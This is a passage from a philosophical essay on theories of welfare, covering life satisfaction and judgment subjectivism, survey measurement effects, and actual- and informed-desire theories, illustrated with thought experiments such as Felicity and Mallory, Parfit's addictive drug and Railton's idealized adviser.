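Dorsey's later work gives judgment a smaller role. Brown, in *A Plea for Prudence*, points out that Dorsey's book *A Theory of Prudence* (2021) argues only that nothing is good for people unless they value it, although Dorsey is sympathetic to the converse, that whatever people value is good for them. The book also allows projects that unify a life to be worth more to a person than the person values them. Brown suspects that this rests on objectivist intuitions, and asks why love and art should not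 also be worth more to people than they value them.

### Changing one's mind at will

Plant's main objection to the life satisfaction theory is that it makes welfare whimsical. If you decide on Monday that all that matters in your life is having studied some philosophy, which you have done, then under the theory you have the highest possible welfare. If you decide on Tuesday that all that matters is being King of England, your welfare falls to the lowest possible level, even though only your opinion has changed.

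Replying that people aren't this whimsical doesn't answer the objection, just as hedonists can't answer the objection about a machine that produces pleasant illusions by pointing out that nobody has built one. Plant also thinks that if the theory is true, people ought to be whimsical, because deciding that life is going very well takes little effort. Governments could then raise welfare by encouraging everyone to judge their lives more favourably, without changing incomes or hospitals.

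Sumner's conditions do not solve the problem. A man might judge that his life is going well because Paris is the capital of France. He meets the conditions, since he is right about Paris and nobody manipulated him. A defender could rule out silly reasons, but would then be telling people what may matter to them, which the theory was meant to avoid. Requiring judgments to follow the rules of logic conflicts less with the theory, since authority over one's own good needn't include authority over logic, but it wouldn't rule out the man's judgment.

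The best reply seems to be that people cannot choose their judgments. People can say "my life could not be better" without believing it, and hardly anyone could come to believe it just by trying. Plant considers requiring judgments to be sincere, but objects with the case of a gay man from a deeply religious family who wants to stop believing that his actions are wrong and cannot. If sincere judgments count, Plant says, his life is going badly, and his wish to think otherwise makes no difference. But the man could believe that his actions are wrong without believing that his life is going badly. If he does believe both, the theory implies that his life is going badly, which is unattractive but is what we should expect from a theory about judgments.

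If the judgment must be sincere, people can't have a perfect life just by wishing for it. But the man who sincerely cares only about Paris is still a problem for the theory, as is anyone whose opinion changes for no reason. Dorsey's conditions make some of these changes less likely, since a passing enthusiasm may not survive full consideration, but judgments that are coherent at one time can still change later.

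Dorsey also answers the objection that, on this view, people should lower their standards. As Brown reports, he holds that self-interest gives people reasons to pursue the things that are good for them, not reasons to raise their level of welfare. A pianist therefore has reason to play well, but no similar reason to stop caring about the piano because indifference is easier to satisfy. This avoids the bad advice, but it does not change how well off a person who followed it would be.

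### Infants and nihilists

Some people make no judgments about their welfare. Newborn babies like milk and dislike cold, but surely none of them thinks that anything is good for them, let alone that their life is going well overall. If welfare requires such a judgment, nothing can benefit or harm a baby. Plant makes the same point with a dog, Fido, whose owner sets him on fire to keep warm. Fido howls, but he cannot judge that his life as a whole has got worse.

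Sumner hoped to avoid this by saying that any creature that can feel pleasure and pain can be satisfied or dissatisfied with its life. As Plant replies, feeling pain is much easier than taking stock of one's life. Taking stock probably requires some sense of oneself over time and some standard to judge one's life by.

Asking what Fido would judge if he could gives Fido himself no authority over his welfare, because the judgment would be a cleverer dog's. The same method would also let us ask how satisfied Mount Everest would be if it could think, even though a mountain has no welfare.

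Another option is to have one theory for infants and another for adults. Kelley discusses an objection from Eden Lin, who asks us to imagine a baby who is doing very well because she has far more pleasure than pain. She grows old enough to form beliefs about what is good for her but hasn't yet formed any, and her pleasures are the same as before. If judgment subjectivism starts to apply to her at that point, her welfare drops to zero, and it is hard to see why it would.

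Dorsey replies in *Why should Welfare 'Fit'?* (2017), where he also admits that there had been little argument for the idea that a person's good must resonate with them. He says that whatever is good for a creature must have a kinship with it, and that this kinship differs between kinds of creature. For a creature that can value things, valuing creates the kinship, so gaining that ability changes what its good consists in. This explains why the theory might change, but it doesn't make the sudden drop any easier to believe.

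Kelley's objection doesn't depend on what babies can do. Felicity is a philosophy professor who became convinced in graduate school that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She goes on to have a happy marriage, loving children, a successful career and many friends, plays the piano expertly, and dies painlessly at eighty-five with her family around her. Mallory reached the same conclusion in a similar seminar. Her captors torture her daily in a secret prison, her partner has divorced her and her children despise her. Because neither woman believes that anything is good or bad for her, judgment subjectivism implies that nothing benefits Felicity, nothing harms Mallory, and Felicity's later life is no better for her than Mallory's is for Mallory.

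Dorsey cannot apply the theory for infants to these women, because they are able to judge what is good for them. They have considered the question and answered "nothing". Sumner's theory has the same problem, because authentic happiness includes the judgment that one's life is going well.

A defender might doubt that Felicity means it, on the grounds that someone who marries and practices the piano must think these things are good for her. But she may want pleasure for its own sake and expect to get it from them. A judgment subjectivist has to allow that people can want things without judging that those things are good for them, or the theory would hardly differ from the desire theory. For the same reason, it would be risky to treat Mallory's screams as an implicit judgment that torture is bad for her, since counting any strong aversion as a judgment would turn the theory into one about aversions.

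The defender could instead say that what is good for Felicity is whatever she would believe is good for her if she were fully informed and fully rational. If the information includes facts about what is good for her, those facts don't depend on her judgment, which contradicts the theory. If it leaves them out, she might not change her mind. It is also unclear why she would be irrational. Kelley imagines that she correctly notices she does not believe anything is good for her, then reads Dorsey and accepts his theory. From these two beliefs, she can validly conclude that nothing is good for her.

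A determined judgment subjectivist can accept all this and accuse Kelley of assuming that the theory is false. Kelley answers that any counterexample assumes something its target denies. I find the case of Mallory especially hard to dismiss. People disagree about why torture is bad for those who suffer it, but changing their opinions about metaphysics does not seem to make it any less bad for them.

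### What is the judgment about?

If judging that something is good for me makes it good for me, it is unclear what I am judging. W. D. Ross raised a similar problem in *The Right and the Good* (1930) for the view that an act is right only if the person doing it believes it is right. If the belief is that the act is right regardless of what anyone believes, the belief is false, because on this view no act is right regardless of what anyone believes. If the belief is that the act is right when the person believes it is right, we have to ask what that second belief is about, and so on without end.

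A woman who judges that friendship is good for her probably thinks it would be good for her whatever she believed. If so, the theory implies that her judgment is partly mistaken, even though it also implies that friendship is good for her. If she means only that friendship is good for her when she judges it so, her judgment is about her own judgments rather than about friendship.

The objection is strongest against someone who offers the theory as a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes a related worry about theories that explain goodness as what it is fitting to desire. If desiring something involves thinking it good, those theories seem circular. Some of their defenders reply that a circular account can still explain something. A judgment subjectivist can also deny offering a definition. People understand "good for me" well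 enough to argue about it without a theory of what makes things good for them, so the woman can judge that friendship is good for her without having such a theory. The literature on this problem includes *The Circularity of Welfare Judgements* (2025) in the *Journal of Ethics*.

That reply seems to me to rescue the meaning of the judgment, but it leaves people who accept the theory with nothing to base their judgments on. A small calculation makes this clearer. Let $w$ be a person's welfare from 0 to 10 and $e$ the person's own estimate of it. Suppose that the other facts of the person's life, such as friendships and health, are worth $h = 6$, and that the estimate has weight $k$:

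$$w = (1-k)\,h + k\,e$$

The estimate is accurate when $e = w$. Substituting gives $(1-k)\,e = (1-k)\,h$. If $k$ is less than 1, the only accurate estimate is $e = h = 6$, even if $k$ is 0.9 and the person's opinion mostly determines her welfare. With $k = 0.5$, someone who starts with an estimate of 9 has a welfare of 7.5. If she notices this and revises her estimate to 7.5, her welfare becomes 6.75, and further revisions bring both her estimate and her welfare closer to 6.

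If $k = 1$, welfare equals the estimate and $h$ disappears. Both sides of the equation are then zero whatever $e$ is, so estimates of 2, 6 and 9 are all accurate. However hard she thinks, she will find no reason to prefer one to another.

An observer is in a better position than she is to work out her welfare. Someone who knew her temperament, upbringing and recent conversations might be able to predict that she will settle on a rating of 7, and on this theory that would also be her welfare. So a model could predict her welfare from the causes of her opinion, even though those causes give her no reason to hold it.

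### Judgments that refer to themselves

When $k = 1$, there are too many consistent answers. Some theories also produce cases with no consistent answer. In Ben Bradley's paradox of desire, which Davies quotes, a man called Epimenides has just two desires. He wants an apple, with strength 5, and doesn't get it. He also wants his life to go badly for him, with strength 10. Suppose that a satisfied desire adds its strength to his welfare and a frustrated one subtracts it.

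If his second desire, that his life go badly, is satisfied, his welfare is $-5 + 10 = +5$. His life is then going well, so the desire is not satisfied. If the desire is frustrated, his welfare is $-5 - 10 = -15$. His life is then going badly, so the desire is satisfied, and there is a contradiction either way.

Judgment subjectivism avoids this version. Epimenides would have to judge that it is intrinsically good for him that his life goes badly. That judgment is incoherent, so Dorsey's coherence condition excludes it. Only the apple then counts toward his welfare, which is $-5$.

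Davies shows that the condition does not rule out a different case. Pythagoras has made many judgments about what is good for him. Exactly nine have been satisfied and the rest frustrated, and their contributions to his welfare sum to zero. He also judges that it is good for him if fewer than ten of his judgments about his good are satisfied. Davies calls this judgment Ten.

If Ten is satisfied, then together with the other nine there are ten satisfied judgments, so Ten is not satisfied. If Ten is frustrated, only nine judgments are satisfied, which is fewer than ten, so Ten is satisfied. Since everything else balances, we cannot say whether his life as a whole went well, badly or neither.

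Coherence does not obviously exclude Ten, because Ten is unproblematic in most lives. If eight of Pythagoras's other judgments were satisfied, Ten would be the ninth and the total would stay below ten. If ten others were satisfied, Ten would be frustrated. The paradox arises only if exactly nine others are satisfied. Davies compares Pythagoras to a customer who judges that it would be good to have each of two cakes but can afford only one, and who is therefore unlucky rather than incoherent. The gourmand is different, because no amount of money could make Julia Child's cooking non-French.

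Full consideration would rule out the Ten case if Pythagoras avoided the number only because he thought it brought bad luck. But Davies imagines that the superstition began in childhood and that Pythagoras now cares about avoiding ten for its own sake, even when reminded of how it started. We may think this irrational, but a judgment subjectivist cannot say that ten is not bad for Pythagoras, because on this view that is for him to decide.

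One could count only values that a person can fulfil together. Davies objects that hard choices would then involve no loss. Someone who values being both a chef and an accountant gives something up by becoming a chef, but under this rule the abandoned career would no longer count. Another option is to exclude any judgment that defeats itself. Davies sees no reason to do this except to avoid the paradox.

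I doubt that the paradox is as serious as Mallory's case. Sentences such as "this sentence is false" cause similar trouble for truth, but few people conclude that nothing is true. A theory could allow that in rare cases a person's lifetime welfare has no definite value. The bare life satisfaction theory doesn't need this exception, because it doesn't count satisfied judgments. On that theory, Pythagoras's life went well if he judges that it did.

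### From the judgment to the survey answer

Even if the bare life satisfaction theory were true, self-reported scores would be an informative but imperfect guide to welfare. Plant cites findings that 96 to 99 percent of people asked about their life satisfaction answer the question, and that people who report more dissatisfaction with their jobs are more likely to leave them. But researchers have also found that answers depend on how the question is asked.

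Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, asked people about their marriages or relationships and about their lives as a whole. The answers correlated at 0.32 when the general question came first and at 0.67 when the relationship question came first, possibly because that question had brought the relationship to mind. The correlation fell to 0.18 when the researchers introduced the two questions together, perhaps because people thought their second answer should exclude what they had covered in the first. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the basic comparison with several thousand people in *Many Labs 2* and did not find the effect; the correlation was slightly weaker when the relationship question came first.

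Other order effects look more robust. In *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (2012), Angus Deaton examined a daily Gallup survey of about a thousand people. Asking people political questions before they rated their lives lowered their ratings by more than the worst of the financial crisis did.

The best-known finding about mood comes from *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*, by Schwarz and Clore (1983). They telephoned fewer than a hundred people, who reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, unless the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. In *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, Lucas and Lawless (2013) looked for the same pattern in the answers of more than a million Americans. Most kinds of weather made no difference, and the few effects were tiny. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine experiments on mood and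 life satisfaction and found little support for the large effects in the early work. Mood may still affect people's answers somewhat, but the weather study is poor evidence that it dominates them.

The numbers printed on a scale can also change people's answers. In *Rating Scales* (1991), Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how successful they had been in life. On a scale from 0 to 10, 34 percent chose 5 or lower, but on a scale from −5 to 5, only 13 percent chose the equivalent, 0 or lower. When zero is in the middle, people seem to read the lower numbers as failure and not just a lack of success.

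We can reasonably call the scale effect a reporting error, since people probably thought the same about their lives and marked it differently. Order effects are harder to classify. If people already have an opinion of their lives and the political questions distort how they express it, the report is wrong. But if they form the opinion only when someone asks, the questions may have shaped the opinion itself. On the bare theory, the interviewer would then have made their lives worse for as long as they held the lower opinion.

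A model with the bare life satisfaction theory's concept of welfare would need to represent a person's judgment of their life and separate it from the effects of wording, scales and politeness. It could estimate how well the baker is doing today without representing the theft. If the baker privately rates their life an eight but marks seven, the report understates the baker's welfare by one point.

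Sumner's information condition can make the gap much larger, even if the baker reports the judgment perfectly, because the model needs information about the theft and must predict a judgment the baker may never make. Under Dorsey's theory, the model must determine what the baker would still value after full consideration, and then check whether the baker has it.

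## Is welfare getting what one actually wants?

Mallory, the tortured prisoner who believes that nothing is good or bad for anyone, still badly wants the torture to stop. The desire theory of welfare holds that it is good in itself for people to get what they want, and bad for them to want something and not get it, so her desire is enough to make the torture bad for her. The theory applies just as easily to babies and dogs, who want milk and company but have no opinion about how their lives are going. Its simplest form, the actual-desire theory, counts the desires people really have, not the ones they would have if they knew more.

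### Adding up desires

Parfit described the way of calculating welfare used above for Epimenides and his apple, in which each fulfilled desire adds its strength and each unfulfilled one subtracts it. If desire $i$ has strength $s_i$, and $m_i$ is $+1$ when the world is as the person wants it and $-1$ when it isn't, then welfare is

$$W = \sum_i s_i m_i$$

Parfit called theories of this kind summative.

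Satisfying some desires doesn't seem to add to a person's welfare. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, imagines a woman who wants it to snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. She cancels the trip, and then it snows. She gets what she wanted, but it does her no good. Desire theorists therefore usually count only desires for things wanted for their own sake. Heathwood has doubts about this restriction, because a father may want to see top grades on his son's report card only as a means to something else, yet seeing them seems good for him.

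Whether an unmet desire makes a person worse off is also open to question. On what Heathwood calls the Frustration View, having a desire frustrated is the basic bad that corresponds to the good of having one satisfied. One could instead hold that an unmet desire has no effect on welfare, or that it is bad for people only if it bothers them. These views differ most when people don't know that a desire is unmet.

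Desires also change over time. Suppose a man has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but dreads it when the day comes. It would be odd to tell him to jump for the sake of his younger self. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, argues that people benefit from something only while they both want it and have it, and that the benefit at any moment equals the strength of the desire then. On this view, jumping would not benefit the man, because he doesn't want to jump on his birthday.

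This rule also excludes benefits and harms after death, since the dead want nothing. Parfit accepted that such benefits and harms are possible. He imagined that he wants above all to be a successful parent, but makes mistakes that ruin his children's lives only after he has died. He thought a desire theorist should say that this made his life worse, because he failed at one of the things he cared about most.

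### Choosing something and being drawn to it

You and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You say you're full and let your friend have it. You crave the slice all evening, but you would make the same choice again. Which outcome did you want more?

Heathwood (2019) uses this case in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* to separate two senses of "want". In the behavioral sense, wanting something means being disposed to try to get it, so you most wanted your friend to have the slice. In the other sense, wanting something means finding it genuinely appealing, so you most wanted to eat the slice yourself. If welfare depends on behavioral desires, you did what was best for you and sacrificed nothing by being generous. If it depends on genuine attraction, you gave up something good for you, which seems right.

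Strength also means something different in each sense of desire. In the behavioral sense, your strongest desire is for the option you would choose, and your next strongest is for the one you would choose if the first were unavailable. These hypothetical choices may give only a ranking, and we cannot add up rankings. In the attraction sense, the strength of a desire is how much the thing appeals to you.

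In another of Heathwood's cases, which he takes from Fred Feldman, Lois overhears someone at a museum say it would be horrible to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees but feels nothing, because she knows dinosaurs are extinct. She would still pay more to avoid being eaten than to get almost anything else she wants that day. If we measure a desire's strength by what a person would choose, overhearing the remark gave her a very strong desire, which is fulfilled, and so made her much better off. Heathwood concludes that only genuine attraction matters to welfare. His view also fits the resonance constraint better, since people can pursue things that don't appeal to them.

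### The thing wanted, or wanting it and getting it

Suppose Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner, and does. In *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, Van Weelden (2018) asks what is good for her. On the object view, it is meeting Shatner. On the combination view, it is the combination of her wanting to meet him and meeting him.

Both views can give Evangeline the same level of welfare, but they explain it differently. On the object view, her desire makes the meeting good for her, when it would otherwise have had no value. On the combination view, the desire and the meeting together are good for her, whatever she thinks of that combination. She may not care about it at all, because she wants to meet Shatner, not to have a satisfied desire. Van Weelden concludes that the combination view is an objective theory with satisfied desires as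 the only item on its list of goods.

That conclusion depends on where we draw the line between subjective and objective. Heathwood's definition counts a good as subjective if it involves a favorable attitude, so the combination of wanting something and getting it is subjective. But the object view gives Evangeline more authority, because her wanting a thing makes it good for her. On either view, a model would need the same facts to calculate her welfare, namely whether she wanted to meet Shatner and whether she met him.

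### An undiscovered affair

A desire is not a judgment about welfare, and whether it is fulfilled depends on the world. People can therefore be wrong about what they want, whether they have it, or both.

Suppose Clara wants three things: a faithful partner (with strength 10), work that goes well (5), and a home by the sea (3). She has the last two, but her partner has been having an affair for years, and she will never find out. She rates her life nine out of ten.

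Clara would calculate her welfare as $10 + 5 + 3 = 18$, but because of her partner's affair, the correct sum is $-10 + 5 + 3 = -2$. Now suppose she also misjudges how strong her desires are, and thinks her desire about work has strength 10 and her desire for a faithful partner only 5. Even if someone told her about the affair, she would at first calculate her welfare as $-5 + 10 + 3 = 8$, which is still too high.

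Desire theorists disagree about whether ignorance should matter in this way. Forrester discusses a view that Heathwood defended in 2006, on which people benefit from believing that they have what they want, whether or not they do. Forrester thinks they benefit only if they have it and are aware of having it. The two views differ on whether Clara is better off in her actual situation than she would be if her partner were faithful but she were certain of an affair.

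| What counts | Affair, but she trusts her partner | No affair, but she is certain there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the desire is met | −2 | 18 |
| Whether the desire is met, but unmet desires add nothing | 8 | 18 |
| Whether she believes it is met | 18 | −2 |
| Whether it is met and she is aware of it | −2, or 8 if unmet desires add nothing | 8 |

The third row makes deceiving oneself as good as having a faithful partner. Forrester objects that people trying to improve their lives are mainly trying to change the world, not their own beliefs. The first two rows have the opposite problem, since a score of 18 seems far too high for a woman who is miserable about an affair that isn't happening. A defender could reply that Clara also has an unmet desire to know that her partner is faithful. Forrester thinks this reply doesn't work in general, because a dog that wants its owner home gets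 no benefit while the owner is hiding in the bathroom, and dogs presumably have no desires about knowledge.

### Which desires count?

The standard objection to counting every desire is Parfit's case of a stranger whom he wants to recover. If every desire counts, the stranger's recovery makes Parfit's life go better even if he never hears of it. The Success Theory avoids this objection by counting only desires about one's own life. On this theory, if Parfit were in exile and an avalanche killed one of his children, his life would not go worse. But if his children's lives failed because he had brought them up badly, his life would go worse even if he never learned of it, because he wanted to be a successful parent.

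It is hard to say what makes a desire "about one's own life". A man might want to live in a universe with an even number of stars, which is a desire about himself only in a technical sense. Counting only desires about one's own life also seems to exclude too much. Heathwood points out that some people care as much about whether their team wins as about almost anything in their own lives, and a win seems good for them.

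Von Kriegstein (2018), in *Scales for Scope*, considers restricting the theory by people's motives instead. L. W. Sumner wanted apartheid to end because it was unjust, not for his own sake, and he thought this was why its end did not benefit him. But many parents want their children to thrive for the children's sake, and it would be a mistake to say the parents don't benefit when their children thrive.

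Von Kriegstein suggests we stop looking for a line between desires that matter to welfare and desires that don't. Every desire theory already needs a scale for how much each desire matters, and a desire that doesn't matter at all is at the bottom of it. His scale uses either how pleasant the attitude is or how committed the person is to the thing they want. Parfit felt a moment's sympathy for the stranger and did nothing about it, so the stranger's recovery would do little or nothing for Parfit's welfare.

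Forrester replies with the example of a deranged physicist who is fiercely committed to the number of atoms in the universe being prime. If it is prime, von Kriegstein's scale implies that the physicist benefits greatly from a fact nobody could discover. Forrester's awareness requirement avoids this result and also handles the case of the stranger. But it implies that an author who spends years on a book and has it smuggled out of a repressive country gains nothing from its success abroad if the news never reaches him. Forrester accepts this. For those who think an undiscovered affair can harm someone, it is hard to see why an undiscovered success could not benefit someone. For them, von Kriegstein's scale seems the better reply, though they must then accept that the physicist benefits too.

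### The addictive drug

Parfit's second objection is about adding up desires. He imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. After that, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will give you all the supplies you need. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, but going without one for more than an hour would be very painful. You would mildly prefer not to be an addict.

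Suppose the morning desire has strength 9 and your wish not to be addicted has strength 2. Each day then adds $9 - 2 = 7$ to your welfare, or more than 2,500 a year. The summative theory implies that Parfit has done you an enormous favor, which is hard to believe.

A desire theory could ignore any desire that the person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejected this because people in great pain intensely want it to end, and would prefer not to have that desire. A theory that ignored the desire would imply that their pain isn't bad for them. He preferred to count only global desires, which are about one's life as a whole. On this view, an addiction makes your life worse if you would prefer a life without it. But some people never think about their lives as a whole, and Heathwood notes that animals can't, although their lives can still go well or badly.

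A better reply uses Heathwood's distinction between the two senses of "want". As Parfit describes the case, nothing about the injection appeals to you; you are just disposed to take it. The morning desire then doesn't count toward your welfare, which leaves only your dislike of being addicted. This has some support in psychology, where Kent Berridge has argued that wanting can occur without liking and that this helps explain addiction. If the drug did appeal to you every morning and had no bad effects, Heathwood thinks giving it to you would be more like introducing you to a new food or hobby, which would benefit you even if you wished you had never started.

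### Desires that shrink to fit

People who can't get what they want sometimes stop wanting it. Suppose a woman grows up where girls may not go to secondary school. At fifteen, she has a loving family and the respect of her neighbors, which she wants with a combined strength of 14, but she also wants to be a doctor, with strength 10. By forty, she still has the family and the respect, but she no longer wants to be a doctor. Her score has risen from $14 - 10 = 4$ to 14 without any new opportunities. Philosophers call desires that adjust to limited options adaptive preferences. They are a serious problem for the actual-desire theory, which seems to imply that deprivation stops harming people once they get used to it.

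A desire theorist can reply that the woman is still missing out. Parfit thought we should compare two lives by considering the desires she would have in each. As a doctor, she might have had many more desires and fulfilled most of them, for a score of 30, so her contentment with 14 doesn't show that it was the best she could have had. But if most of her ambitions as a doctor would have come to nothing, the narrow life might have had the higher score.

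It also has an awkward consequence, which Heathwood illustrates with a "complacency pill". A billionaire offers to move you to a city you dislike, with friends and a career that don't interest you, and to give you a pill that will make you want all of them. More of your desires would be fulfilled than in your present life, but hardly anyone would accept. We could explain the refusal by judging both lives by your present desires. But the same method, applied to the woman's two lives at forty, would imply that becoming a doctor would have done little for her.

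Her desire may never have gone away. She may have stopped talking about medicine and making plans, but still feel a pang whenever she sees a woman doctor. On Heathwood's view the attraction is what matters, so she still has an unmet desire. This probably describes many real people. If the attraction has gone, an actual-desire theorist can say that she has missed out on other satisfactions and that her society treated her unjustly, but not that she now suffers from an unmet desire to be a doctor. Other theorists appeal instead to what she would want if she knew more about the alternatives.

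### What choices and stated preferences miss

Economists adopted the desire theory largely because it made welfare easier to measure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to compare, whereas choices are visible and reveal what people prefer. Economists could use choices to rank a person's preferences, and money to put a value on satisfying them. A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, still thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, and treated money as an indirect measure of them. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and held that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. Heathwood remarks that making welfare easy to measure is no sign that a theory of it is true.

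Choices are imperfect evidence of welfare even if the desire theory is true. They depend on beliefs as well as desires, so when Clara stays with her partner, an observer might wrongly conclude that she has what she wants. People also have strong desires about things they can't affect, such as whether their team wins. And they often choose against what attracts them, like Heathwood's smoker, who craves cigarettes for a month and never gives in. Judging by his choices, he got what he most wanted every day, but he would say the month was terrible.

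Researchers can learn about some of these desires by asking people what they want. A survey could ask Clara how much she cares about having a faithful partner, which her purchases might never reveal. But stated preferences can reflect politeness and ideals as much as attraction. Someone who wants the last slice of pizza, for example, may turn it down and falsely claim to be full. And even if Clara accurately reported that she wants a faithful partner, her answer would not show whether she has one.

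To represent welfare on the actual-desire theory, a model would need to represent what people want, how strongly they want it, and whether the world is as they want it to be. It would also have to interpret each desire as the person does. For instance, whether secret messages to an old lover count as unfaithful depends partly on what Clara means by a faithful partner. The model would also need to include facts that the person never learns. Like the theft from the baker, an affair that Clara never suspects doesn't change her predicted survey answer, but on the simple summative theory it lowers her welfare from 18 to −2.

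## Is welfare what a person would want if fully informed?

Clara is wrong only about whether she has what she wants, but people can also be wrong about the things they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who began training as a monk very young and has led a sheltered life. He can remain a monk, or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what either job is like, so he chooses to stay. He might well be better off outside, even though staying is what he wants for his life as a whole. Informed-desire theorists conclude that his good depends on what he would want if he knew what all three lives were like.

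### Brandt's test and Railton's adviser

Ignorance can make people want things that do them no good and keep them from wanting things that would benefit them. Sobel gives an example of each. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Someone else has no desire to eat pineapple but would love the taste.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed putting desires through what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly, at times when those facts can affect what he wants. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this treatment or arise from it. In this treatment, the monk would come to picture years in a kitchen or a garden as clearly as he now pictures years of prayer.

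If she were fully informed, the woman who gave up wanting to be a doctor might want to be one again. But Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, thinks that cases like hers count against idealizing. On this view, a theory of welfare should not erase or replace the desires she has adapted to her situation, and it can keep them while still explaining why her welfare involves more than fulfilling them.

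It is hard to say how much the informed person must know. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) traces how the requirements grow. The person must know about the alternatives to an option, because a sensible choice depends on them, and must be able to understand the information. Even then, he may not know enough to choose between two films, since only someone who has seen both knows how they would affect him. So he must have experienced every life open to him. He must also reason well about means and ends.

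A person's fully informed self may have little in common with the person whose welfare is in question. Shemmer imagines an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self would love a hard problem to work on, but that has little to do with what would be good for the laborer. Full information can also remove the desire for something the person needs. A woman lost in a strange city would benefit from a map, but her fully informed self knows the way and has no use for one.

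Peter Railton's solution, published in 1986, was to ask what the informed self would want the actual self to want. If $S^{+}$ is $S$ with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning, thinking about $S$'s present situation, then:

$$x \text{ is good for } S \;\leftrightarrow\; S^{+} \text{ would want } S \text{ to want } x$$

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids. Likewise, the lost woman's adviser would want her to want a map.

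The adviser's wishes for $S$ might not be for $S$'s benefit. In Shemmer's example, a man wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, but this is no evidence that doing so would be good for the neighbor. Sobel once suggested that a fully informed self might find the actual self so pathetic as to wish it dead. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting someone's welfare, which the formula is supposed to define. Shemmer also considers an adviser who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. The adviser wants $S$ to convert too, though converting would be unreasonable from $S$'s standpoint. Shemmer would therefore allow only advice that the adviser could justify, at least to someone $S$ has good reason to trust. He thinks this is the only coherent reading of Railton's formula, but that it conflicts with ordinary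 intuitions about welfare.

### Could one mind know every life?

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable because nobody could have the knowledge it requires. Suppose the adviser learns about lives by living them one after another. After a life that includes a first kiss, the adviser can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone, so the early lives distort the later ones. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end, each life's first kiss feels like one. But the adviser may have judged the lives differently at different stages, and it is unclear which judgment should count.

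Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. People experience events from a point of view, and some points of view exclude each other. A believer may experience an hour of prayer as time spent with God, while an atheist experiences it as an hour of silence. The monk's adviser could remember both, but he would have to compare them as either a believer or a nonbeliever, and neither would be a neutral judge of the monastery.

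Rosati also doubted that the adviser has any authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Someone who hears what her informed self wants for her might dismiss it as not really her. Rosati was particularly worried about people whose ideals conflict with their present motives, such as a timid man who wants to become brave. The theory seems to identify him with his present motives and so leave out his ideals. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that his ideals are among his motives, so his informed self would start from them too.

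The LessWrong essay *Against utilitarianism* collects several replies to Sobel to find out whether his argument threatens coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The essay's main reply is that Sobel assumes the informed self must never err, and that if it may sometimes err, incomplete information and occasional contradictions don't matter.

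That is a good reply for someone who uses informed selves as a guide to welfare. Someone who thinks that the preferences of informed selves make things good for us can't use it, because there would then be no independent fact for those preferences to get wrong. A commenter on the essay has a better suggestion for this second theorist, which is that a theory of welfare need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness need not classify every head. If some well-informed versions of the monk would recommend the garden and others the monastery, perhaps neither life is better for him.

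Sobel's examples are most damaging to theories that require knowledge of every possible life, whereas the monk needs to know about only three jobs. Mark Murphy, who rejects informed-desire theories for other reasons, observed that a theory that required less knowledge might escape the objection. Sobel himself still thought in 2009 that informed-desire theories were the most plausible theories of wellbeing.

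### When the order matters

Even with only two jobs, the order in which someone learns about them can determine which he prefers, because learning about one can change how the other seems. Suppose the monk spends a year in the monastery and a year in the garden before choosing. Whichever he tries first appeals to him with strength 6. If he starts in the monastery, a year of silence makes the gardeners' chatter tiresome, and the garden's appeal is only 3. If he starts in the garden, he finds the monastery lonely after a year of company, and its appeal is only 2.

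| Order | Appeal of monastery | Appeal of garden | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery, then garden | 6 | 3 | Monastery |
| Garden, then monastery | 2 | 6 | Garden |

He has lived the same two lives and made no mistake about either, whichever came first, but the theory implies that their order determines whether the monastery or the garden is better for him.

If we averaged the two orders, the garden would win by 4.5 to 4. But ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and it is not obvious why every order should have equal weight. The monk has no desire that his good depend on an average. A philosopher who chooses the rule because it gives sensible answers must already have some idea of what is good for the monk.

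Sobel describes a test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which the testers cleanse the person's palate between flavors and vary the order. This works because tasting one flavor rarely has a lasting effect on how much we like another. But a year in a monastery may permanently change what a person wants.

Unstable preferences are a problem even for people who know exactly what to expect. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines that you will prefer being single if you marry and prefer being married if you stay single. More information won't help, because you already know you would prefer whichever life you didn't choose.

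### The grass-counter

The grass-counter example comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In the encyclopedia's version, a brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. She isn't mistaken about grass or mathematics, and she doesn't waver. If her good is what she wants when fully informed, she should spend her life counting grass.

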